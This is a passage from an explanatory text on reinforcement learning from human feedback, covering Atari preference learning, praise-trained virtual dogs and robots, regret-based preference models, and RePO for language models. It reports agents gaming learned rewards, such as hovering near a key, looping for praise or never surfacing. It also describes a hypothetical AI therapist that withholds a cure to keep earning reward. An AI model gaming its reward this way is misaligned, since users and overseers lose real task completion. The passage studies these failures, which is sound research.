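A peer reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues worried that humans might be bad at giving preferences, since careless labelling could produce poor scores without any misguided shaping. To test this, the researchers deliberately introduced errors into synthetic labels at several rates. Their human labellers had made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons. Errors at those rates had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes therefore explain part of the failure in that game, but probably not much of the failures in Pong and Breakout.

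Random mistakes do less harm than consistently wrong guidance because they don't favour any behaviour. Suppose a labeller would pick the better clip 90% of the time but accidentally reverses 10% of their labels. The better clip still wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comparisons, so with enough labels the network can recover the right order. But a labeller who always prefers hits to points pushes the network in the same direction, and more labels teach it the wrong order more precisely.

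Montezuma's Revenge is probably more sensitive because its points are rare. Most pairs of clips contain no points and end in a tie, which leaves few informative labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they counted mistakes. If they included every choice that disagreed with the score, the 5 to 10% they reported includes some deliberate guidance. Accidental mistakes would then have been rarer and would explain even less.

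### Training on a frozen reward

In all these runs, labelling continued while the agent trained. To test how useful a finished reward was, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward network from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. No agent did significantly better this way, although a complete reward ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. The learned reward rose as they trained, while their game scores collapsed.

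*Goal Misgeneralisation*, an online list of unintended behaviour in AI systems, describes how the agents behaved in three games. In Hero, the agent kept shooting at a spider and missing. In Montezuma's Revenge, it repeatedly moved towards a key without picking it up, and in Private Eye it kept looking left and right.

Moving towards the key without taking it closely resembles pacing beside the goal, but here human guidance probably didn't cause it. The researchers chose the best of several runs, and each human experiment had only one, so the frozen rewards almost certainly came from synthetic labels. The network may have assigned reward to the approach to the key as well as to its capture, the same blurring that may have helped agents learn in the 2017 robot tasks. Ibarz and colleagues observe that agents can exploit such badly timed rewards. The blurring does harm when an agent can collect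 reward for the approach without finishing the task.

Continued labelling can correct a learned reward that leads the agent to hover near the key. Once the agent spends much of its time hovering, clips of this behaviour appear in the comparisons. The labeller ranks them below clips in which the agent scores, and the learned reward for hovering falls. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the learned reward was frozen, and concluded that keeping a human in the training loop effectively prevents it in Atari games.

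The evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from experiments in which the labeller was a program that read the score, and so never mistook hovering for success. Even with continued labelling, the score sometimes fell for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. People correct the agent less reliably. In the human experiments, fresh labels arrived about every six hours, or 1.2 million steps, and the agents still fell into reward pits. More labels can correct a network that has learned the labeller's preferences wrongly, but they don't help when the labeller approves of an agent merely reaching for a key. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether better reward models can overcome such exploitation in practice, and calls this possibly the method's greatest weakness.

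### Learned reward against the game's score

Ibarz and colleagues also compared their agents with DQfD agents trained on the true reward. Both groups of agents had the expert's recordings, but the learned rewards came from synthetic and automatic labels, so the comparison does not test human labelling.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Expert's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
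| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

The learned reward did better than the true reward in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. The caveat about Enduro applies to every game, since the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. The researchers say DQfD would do very badly if it received the true reward that rarely. The scores in the true-reward column may also be inflated, since *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* reports the best stretch of 3 million steps in training, averaged over four runs.

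The win in Pong probably reflects a weak baseline. Christiano and colleagues had found that A3C scored 20 in Pong with synthetic labels, about the same as with the true reward. DQfD's score of 11 with the true reward therefore suggests that it had trouble with the game. Demonstrations don't explain the win, because agents without them also reached 19.

Private Eye is better evidence that guidance can help. Ordinary synthetic labels seriously damaged performance in that game, and only the automatic labels, which favoured the expert's clips, reversed this. They made the learned reward depend partly on how closely the agent resembled the expert. This was guidance, like the labellers' preference for exploration, but it favoured a route that the expert had followed to a high score.

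Seaquest has the widest gap, and again no human labeller caused it. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agents never learned to surface. Part of the cause is that comparisons record which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 100 points and a clip worth 11 get the same label when compared with a clip worth 10. The learned reward therefore failed to reflect how many more points the game gives for bringing a full load of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. The agents received a small penalty when the game ended, but they could gain more reward than that by staying underwater and shooting for longer.

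### Demonstrations without a tunnel

Good Breakout players break through the wall in one place and send the ball through the gap. The ball then bounces around behind the wall and destroys many bricks without touching the paddle. The expert in the recordings never did this and averaged only 38 points.

The automatic labels built this weakness into the reward. They ranked every clip of the expert above the agent's early play, so the network learned to favour screens that looked like the expert's, which never showed a ball behind the wall. The automatic labels made no significant difference in most games, but they lowered the score in Breakout. Recordings used only for imitation had no significant effect in Breakout, although an effect would have been hard to detect because scores varied widely from run to run, depending on whether the agent discovered the tunnel.

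*Observe and Look Further* (2018) reports a bigger gap among agents trained on the true reward. In Breakout, an agent without demonstrations scored 756.5, while two with demonstrations scored 145.1 and 365.5. The agents also differ in other ways, so the demonstrations may account for only part of the gap.

Rohin Shah, summarising the work of Ibarz and colleagues in the *Alignment Newsletter*, argued that poor demonstrations override the more accurate information in the preferences. This surprised him, since people are probably more reliable at judging play than at playing well. He suggested detecting conflicts between the two and following the preferences. Ibarz and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy, gradually weakening the agent's incentive to imitate the expert during training. Scores rose in Enduro, where the expert was poor, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the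 agent still needed the expert's guidance.

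## People training virtual dogs and robots with praise and punishment

In the 2018 Atari experiments, the labellers' preferences for hits, safety and exploration gave agents bad habits and led some into reward pits. The agents treated each judgement as reward to collect, which may not be what the labellers meant. Psychologists and roboticists have studied what people mean by their feedback in a simpler setting, where a person watches a learner and praises or punishes its actions one at a time.

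### Incentives and comments

A parent who gives a toddler a sweet for using the toilet may expect the child to come back for more sweets, or to conclude that using the toilet was correct. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) calls the first use of feedback "reinforcement" and the second "communication".

If the task is a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, the teacher should give the same feedback whether the learner treats it as a reward or as a comment on its action. The appropriate feedback can differ when the task takes several steps. A learner that treats feedback as a reward tries to maximize the total over the whole sequence, so it takes a longer route if that earns more. A learner that treats feedback as a comment uses it only to judge whether each step was right. Ho and colleagues modelled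 this second learner with Bayes' rule. It starts with every policy the teacher could have in mind, and each piece of feedback raises the probability of the policies that would explain it.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that feedback works best as information about the value of an action. In one example, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. When the praise ends after graduation, a student who wrote clearly only to earn it would stop, but one who took it as advice would continue.

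### A loop with four praises and two scoldings

Ho and colleagues tested which kind of feedback people give by asking them to train virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. The left column and top row formed a path, and the other four squares were a garden. The dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right without entering the garden, so the correct route was up, up, right, right.

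In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each. Together, the moves covered every possible step on the grid. After each move, they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise at equal intervals in between.

Suppose a teacher praises every correct step, scolds the dog for walking into or through the garden, and praises it for leaving. The dog can then go up twice, right once, down through two garden squares, and left to where it began. Each lap earns four praises and two scoldings, a total of 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1, and the dog can repeat it. If entering the house earns treats, the direct walk is worth 2.5, and a lap followed by the direct walk is worth 3.5.

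The feedback people gave made this lap worth +1.20 on average. Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one profitable loop among the five the researchers checked. They did so even though 35 people said, when asked, that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to no feedback at all.

The participants mostly followed one of two strategies. Fifteen praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised almost any step along the path, even one leading away from the house. A dog with such a teacher can earn praise at every step by pacing back and forth on the path, without entering the garden. The bonus in the corridor, by contrast, gave no reward for steps back. Misunderstanding the task explains only part of why these participants praised steps away from the house, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned getting there when they described the task beforehand.

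The mixed scale might have confused people, because shocks and treats sound like incentives while scolding and praise sound like comments. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants and separate scales. Of the 40 people who used only physical rewards and punishments, 36 gave feedback that contained profitable loops, as did 35 of the 40 who used only words.

### Teaching a dog that exploits praise

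Praise fades as a learner improves, but slowly, so people may not withdraw it before it does harm. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 37 people train one dog over eight game days. The dog was scripted to improve gradually, walk the correct route perfectly for two days, and then walk the six-step loop on the last day. People's feedback still made the loop worth +0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, reported in 2019, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The loop was then worth +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, although people still praised the correct steps within it.

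These dogs did not learn from the feedback, so in the 2019 study Ho and colleagues gave 180 people a dog that did, controlled by one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised total future feedback, and two inferred what the teacher wanted. By the end of ten game days, people had taught dogs with every algorithm to stay on the path. But only the dogs that inferred what the teacher wanted went into the house reliably. The others tended to stay outside on the path, collecting praise.

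In simulations, a program that punished steps backwards or into the garden, and gave a large reward only for reaching the house, eventually taught the route to all six algorithms, though some learned it faster than others. The human teachers did not move towards this strategy when they saw their dogs looping. They praised the maximising dogs for intermediate steps as much as they praised the others, and gave slightly more praise to the ones that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. Two further experiments, each with 180 people, had the same main result. One removed the dogs' random exploration, and the other replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to avoid a white carpet.

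This is strong evidence that ordinary feedback fails as an incentive scheme, but weaker evidence about what people meant by it. Someone who meant praise as an incentive, but couldn't work out why the dog kept turning back, might have behaved in much the same way. The question about the dogs' preferences rules out only the simplest form of this explanation, in which people don't realise that the loop is attractive to the dog.

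### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone (2014) identified the same problem from the learner's side in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit, and they expected such circuits to be common because people are generous with reward. In two of their earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Some of those trainers were teaching Tetris agents that rarely cleared a line.

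If a task ends when the agent reaches the goal, the agent gets no more reward after finishing. An agent that doesn't discount future reward can collect an unlimited amount by repeating any loop that gives positive total reward, so no reward for finishing is large enough to outweigh it. With discounting, the total from the loop is finite but, as in the corridor, it may still exceed anything a trainer gives for reaching the goal.

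Knox and Stone asked people to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares as fast as possible, using one key worth +1 and another worth −1. The robot built a model of the person's feedback, used it as its reward, and planned with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Its success rate fell as the discount factor rose. The feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit, a loop of moves that earns net positive reward. At each discount factor, the robots that never found the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than the robots that did.

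Unlike the stubborn dog trainers, these trainers seemed to adapt. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect. But they may not have changed their strategy, because a robot that wanders in circles also gives people more to punish. Half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit.

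### A myopic learner or a task without an end

One remedy is to make the learner myopic, with a discount factor of 0, so that it compares only the immediate rewards of its available actions. In the corridor with a bonus of 1 for each step forward, a myopic agent always chooses the step that earns 1 over one that earns 0, so it walks straight to the goal. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier systems trained on human reward had all discounted future rewards unusually heavily, apparently without anyone remarking on it. Positive circuits would explain why heavy discounting worked.

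A myopic agent can learn from feedback which action to take in each state, but not what goal those actions serve. The trainer therefore has to cover every situation, and if its usual route is blocked, the agent has no goal to help it choose another.

The other remedy is to remove the end of the task, so that an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and keeps collecting rewards. In the corridor, an agent that keeps walking forward now gets a bonus at every step, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 before counting the reward at the goal, while pacing is still worth only about 50. But this depends on people withholding praise for steps back. If they praise every step on the path, as 16 of the 39 dog trainers did, pacing earns as many bonuses as walking to the goal.

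In the maze, this change removed the disadvantage of looking ahead. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 succeeded at least as often as myopic ones and learned more about the goal. Knox and Stone placed each of the 19 robots that had trained successfully at 0.99 in ten squares off its usual route, and 18 reached the water from all ten. When they blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while none of the robots with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

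The far-sighted robots knew the map and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times between moves, advantages that few real robots would have. When Knox and Stone limited the planning to routes starting from the robot's current position, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. The trainer's generous rewards had already given nearby squares positive values, while distant squares were still at zero, so the robot stayed where it was. Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning from human reward in complex tasks as a research problem.

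### The same step after bad, middling and good behaviour

Both remedies assume that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green, a middling one avoided it by a needlessly long route, and a good one took the shortest permitted route.

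The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples. The dog then behaved as described for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the middling route, so all participants judged the same first step. Participants gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the step | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
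| Middling | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it improved on earlier bad behaviour and to punish it when it followed middling or good behaviour. Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it can't explain why one group praised the same step that another group punished.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people's feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy, but the resemblance is loose. A middling dog that takes the middling route again is doing as well as before, so its advantage is zero, yet people gave it feedback of −18.3. That was no milder than the feedback for a good dog that had got worse, and the difference was not statistically significant. People seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what it had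 done before.

### Two learning rules

TAMER, an algorithm that Knox and Stone had introduced earlier, is myopic, meaning that it maximises only immediate feedback. Because people take time to react, it spreads each piece of feedback over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second. It then fits a model that predicts the feedback for every action in every state, and chooses the action with the highest prediction. This avoids positive circuits, but it relies on the feedback for an action staying roughly the same.

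MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a different rule, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It works like an actor-critic method such as A3C, but uses the person's feedback in place of advantages from a critic. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives feedback f, its policy changes by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and α sets the size of the change. π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the extra feedback that more probable actions receive because the agent takes them more often.

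If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these changes follow the slope of the expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum. The person's feedback does not have to add up to a total worth maximising. Under any fixed policy, the advantages of the chosen actions average zero in every state, so an agent that settles into a loop stops receiving praise for it.

MacGlashan and colleagues use an example with three actions to show how advantage changes during training. The agent already behaves perfectly everywhere except in one state, where it can choose a bad, a mediocre or a good action. Suppose that these lead to expected returns of 1, 5 and 10. The advantage of each action is its own return minus the return of whatever the agent usually does:

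| What the agent almost always does | Bad action | Mediocre action | Good action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad action | 0 | +4 | +9 |
| Mediocre action | −4 | 0 | +5 |
| Good action | −9 | −5 | 0 |

The teacher praises a mediocre action while the agent performs badly, gives no feedback once the action becomes a habit, and punishes it after the agent has learned something better. This feedback always points the agent towards the next improvement, and the teacher can stop giving it once the agent has mastered the task.

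The same feedback can make TAMER stop choosing a good action. As the good action becomes a habit, the feedback for it falls towards 0, and the model learns to predict lower feedback for it. If the model still predicts +4 for the mediocre action because of earlier praise, the agent switches back to that action.

COACH's guarantee depends on the kind of feedback it receives. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined two alternatives, in which the teacher gives either the immediate reward for each step or a 1 for a correct action and a 0 for an incorrect one. With either kind, the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor. They proved that a variant that discounts feedback by the step at which it arrives converges with both kinds and with advantages.

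Their proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that an agent following the correct policy can keep collecting 1s forever. That assumption can fail in a task that ends at the goal. The corridor's bonus is right-or-wrong feedback, and under it an agent earns more reward by pacing than by finishing.

### Training a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared TAMER and COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1, and tried to teach five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. With COACH, the robot learned all five, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three:

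| Behaviour | COACH | TAMER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approach the ball when it is far away, back off when it is near | learned | learned |
| Back off from a near ball, turn away from a far one | learned | learned |
| Follow the ball | learned | learned |
| Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | learned | failed |
| Go to the cylinder, after following the ball there as a lure | learned | failed |

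The trainer taught the back-and-forth behaviour in two parts, first with the ball and then with the cylinder. While learning the second part, the TAMER robot lost some of what it had learned in the first and drifted off course.

Praise can make a robot trained with TAMER stop doing the right thing. In an experiment designed to show this, researchers used many rapid rewards to teach a robot to stay still in front of a ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once, and it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the rapid series had been, so it lowered the predicted score for staying still below the score for moving forward. Under COACH, any positive feedback for staying still makes staying still more likely.

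The comparison favoured COACH in several ways. The only trainer was a co-author of the paper, who deliberately used the methods that COACH was designed for, such as reducing praise as the robot improved. The results are descriptions of success and failure, without repeated trials or measured error rates. The lure test also depended on a separate feature of COACH, a fading record of past actions that lets one piece of feedback affect many of them. After a reward of +4, this record faded so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier still received about 70% of the credit. TAMER spread its feedback only over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so its failure with the lure is weak evidence about whether feedback is a score or an advantage. The constructed case is better evidence because it isolates the mechanism.

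### Bad teaching or a bad reading of it

Ibarz and colleagues cite this work for the view that people are bad at shaping rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues argue instead that praising improvement and later withdrawing the praise is good teaching, which experienced animal trainers do on purpose. They say it fails when an algorithm treats the feedback as a fixed reward to maximise.

This applies only in part to the Atari labellers, who compared clips instead of scoring actions. A mediocre clip ranks above a bad one and below a good one at any stage of training, so the labels did not have to change sign as the agent improved. But a labeller who preferred clips of an agent heading for a door was still judging its progress, and the agent received that judgment as reward.

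## Preferences that measure good decisions rather than reward

The standard method, from Christiano and colleagues, assumes that labellers add up the reward in each clip and tend to choose the clip with the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. A year later they found that if this is true, the standard method does not recover the true reward, but an agent trained on the result can still learn the right task, and may learn it faster.

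### Two ways to compare clips

Knox and colleagues call the total reward in a clip its partial return. Their alternative measure is regret, the expected return that the agent gave up during the clip by not making the best decisions. In a task without chance events:

regret = V*(first state) − (reward in the clip + V*(last state))

V* is the optimal value function, so the formula compares the agent's best expected return at the start of the clip with the reward it collected plus its best expected return from the end. Optimal play has a regret of 0, and every mistake increases it.

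Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One two-step clip shows it walking towards the goal, and another shows it walking away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because each step away wastes one step and adds another to the way back. If people judge by partial return, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts an even split between the clips. If they judge by regret, it predicts that about 98% will choose the agent walking towards the goal.

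In another example, one car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while a second car scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. Only the second car has lost any reward, so it has the lower partial return, but Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer it.

When a task involves chance, regret is the negative sum of the optimal advantages of the actions in the clip, which leaves out luck. Buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins, but a labeller who judged by partial return would prefer the clip with the winning ticket.

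### Judging a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested which measure describes people better by asking participants recruited online to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a point or two on most moves. Participants learned these values and drove the van before judging any clips. The researchers discarded the data of people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

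The researchers knew the true reward, so they could calculate both measures for every clip. Regret predicted people's choices with an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%. Regret describes the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Among pairs of clips with the same gap in partial return, people still leaned towards the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

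The regret model also worked better with small datasets. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, rewards fitted on the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than rewards fitted on partial return. With about 180 or more, both always did. The experiment did not put partial return at a disadvantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve its results. Without that batch, partial return produced worse driving than random moves.

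### Optimal advantage as a shaped reward

Most systems use the partial-return formula anyway. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines what such systems learn from people who judge by regret. The procedure fits a score to each action so that the clips' total scores explain people's choices. If people choose the clip with less regret, these scores are the optimal advantages, because a clip's optimal advantages sum to its negative regret.

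As in the corridor, taking V* as the potential turns the true reward into the optimal advantage. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ and earns the true reward R then receives

R + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

The first two terms are the return from taking this action and playing perfectly afterwards, and the last term is the return from playing perfectly throughout. The difference is the optimal advantage (on average, if the next state depends on chance). By the shaping theorem, the best policies stay the same.

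Knox and colleagues also prove this directly. In every state, the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. When these advantages are used as rewards, no policy can earn more than 0 in total, and only a policy that always takes a best action earns 0. An agent can therefore act optimally by considering only the next reward, whatever the discount factor.

This may be why learned rewards often train agents well even though partial return describes people's preferences poorly. It can't explain why agents trained from 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better on the 2017 robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward, because a program generated those labels by comparing partial returns.

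The guarantee requires labellers to account for where a clip starts. Suppose two agents each take one good step, one beside the goal and the other far away. Both have a regret of 0, so a labeller who judges by regret is indifferent. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the labeller ignores the starting point and prefers the agent beside the goal, which is why an agent trained on these preferences comes to pace there.

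Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer periods. An AI therapist that earned reward for each short success might never ask for longer ones, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop. The delivery-van study is weak evidence about which model treats starting points correctly, because its test of the van's prospects combined the values of the first and last states into a single number.

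### Loops that come from small errors

The fitted scores only approximate the optimal advantage, and comparisons of equally long clips don't determine their zero point. If every score in the corridor is 0.15 too high, a step forward earns 0.15 instead of 0, and a step back earns about −0.05 instead of −0.20. Pacing back and forth forever then earns about 5.3 in total, while walking to the goal earns about 0.6, so an agent that maximises the total never reaches the goal. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step still walks straight there, because the error raises both scores equally.

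If the scores are too low, every step lowers the agent's total reward, so the agent gains by ending the task. This does no harm in the corridor, where only the goal ends the task, but an agent that should keep a pole balanced may let it fall. Scores that are too high can make the agent loop, as the positive circuits in people's praise for virtual dogs did, but here the loops can arise even if the labellers judge perfectly.

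Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 grid worlds of 3 to 10 squares. A program compared clips by regret, and the researchers fitted scores to its comparisons. One agent treated the scores as reward and maximised the total, while another always took the highest-scoring action. The two agents' performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, each of which used 10 to 1,000 comparisons.

The researchers predicted which agent would do better from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether perfect play would end the task. A positive loop keeps the reward-maximising agent from finishing, which hurts it only if it should finish. The prediction held in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both agents played almost perfectly. Knox and colleagues had formed the hypothesis by analysing 90 small grids, apparently the same ones, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't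 test it on new cases. They also couldn't explain what makes the best loop positive or negative, so designers have little warning of which way an agent will err.

Letting clips run past the end of the task, with extra steps that earn no reward, partly fixes this problem. The extra steps give the scores a reference point of zero. In 30 larger grids, they moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Without them, agents that treated the scores as reward performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by hiding the ends of episodes, so the agent could not choose when to stop.

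Knox and colleagues also tested whether imperfect scores still speed up learning. In 100 grids of up to 150 squares, they fitted scores to 100,000 simulated comparisons and used those scores as the reward for Q-learning. The agents learned faster than with the true reward, and faster still with the exact optimal advantage. The shaping therefore still helps despite some estimation error, but the test conditions were favourable. The comparisons contained no mistakes and far outnumbered the 5,500 that people answered for a whole Atari game. The researchers had also tuned Q-learning on ten sets of learned scores that they knew led to perfect play, which favoured learned scores over the true reward.

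### When labellers have their own idea of good play

The regret model assumes that labellers recognise the best decisions. The simulated labellers always did, because a program calculated V* for them, but a person watching a difficult task often can't.

Some mistakes are harmless. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) considered a labeller who compares the agent with a mediocre player but correctly works out how much better or worse each action is. They proved that the advantage under any fixed policy, when used as reward, ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This again follows from the shaping theorem, with the mediocre player's value function as the potential.

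In this case, treating the scores as reward is better than taking the highest-scoring action. The highest-scoring action is the best one if the mediocre player takes over afterwards, and choosing it each time may improve on that player without reaching perfect play. An agent that maximises the total score can reach perfect play.

The problem is worse if labellers treat their own way of doing the task as perfect and mark down every departure from it. Their habits then score 0 and a better method scores less than 0, so the agent learns to copy the labellers. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they have the same bias.

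Preferences based on wrong beliefs about the environment can also produce bad behavior. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers clips in which it heads left. The scores fitted to these preferences reward moving left even at the left wall, so the robot keeps pushing against the wall.

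The proposed solution is to fit two functions at once, one for the reward in a clip and one for the value that the person attaches to its last state. The mistaken belief then ends up in the second function, and the agent trains on the first. On a 5-by-5 grid, this method recovered the same goal from two simulated people, only one of whom held the mistaken belief, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to be reasonably accurate. It assumes that people judge a clip by its reward plus the value they attach to its last state. If they instead judge by regret and have wrong beliefs, this method fails too.

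Labellers can also misjudge the agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a labeller who judges by regret prefers it. But a car trained on that preference may drive off the cliff if it still drives imperfectly after training.

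Dandekar and colleagues argue that labellers should judge actions by what the agent will be able to do after training. In their simulations, labels that assumed a perfect agent often produced worse policies. In a study with human participants, they also found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) addresses a related mistake by the learning algorithm. If the algorithm assumes that every clip came from perfect play, it will attribute a weak policy's bad results to chance. The paper's method records which policy produced each clip and calculates regret using that policy's own expected return.

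### Teaching people how to judge

If people don't judge the way an algorithm assumes, designers can change the algorithm or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with the delivery van. They aimed to move some participants towards judging by partial return and others towards judging by regret.

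| What the researchers did | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showed the partial return or regret of each clip | clear shift | clear shift |
| Taught people to calculate it, then used the same task | clear shift | clear shift |
| Taught people on one task, then used another | clear shift | no shift |
| Reworded the question | small shift | no significant shift |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only 9 or 10. In practice nobody can show labellers the regret of a clip, since calculating it requires the true reward. Rewording the question is easy, but asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people only slightly towards partial return. The contractors in 2017 had similar instructions, and this result suggests that many of them would have kept looking ahead.

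The failed transfer was to a new task in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new task tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return. But the two clips in each pair started from the same square, so the value of the starting point cancels out. The results therefore fit Marklund's model, in which people ignore the starting point, as well as they fit regret.

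Labels that match the algorithm's assumption don't always lead to a better reward. Rewards learned from the preferences of people taught to judge the van by partial return produced good driving less often than rewards learned from untrained people's preferences. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, because preferences based on it can be consistent with several tasks.

### A reply as a single decision

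Knox and colleagues also apply their account to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers collect comparisons between replies, fit a scoring function to them and train the language model to give replies that score highly. Developers treat each reply as a separate task with a discount factor of 0, even in a long conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because training should also count the reward from later turns. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

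The two readings lead to the same training program, so we can't tell from the success of chatbots which one is right. The difference would matter if developers started adding up scores over a conversation. Scores that were slightly too high could then reward a model for keeping the conversation going, just as they reward pacing in the corridor.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds regret into the training method, RePO. RePO starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward. It scores each step of an answer partly as DPO does, and adds a term for how closely the rest of the answer matches what the trained model would write, compared with what the answer's original model would write.

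The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They compared RePO with DPO and with KTO, a method that learns from separate labels of good and bad answers and borrows from psychological research on how people weigh gains and losses. Arena-Hard tests general requests, with another language model as judge, and MATH is a set of competition problems:

| Test and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
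| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena-Hard, 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard, 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| MATH, 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH, 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

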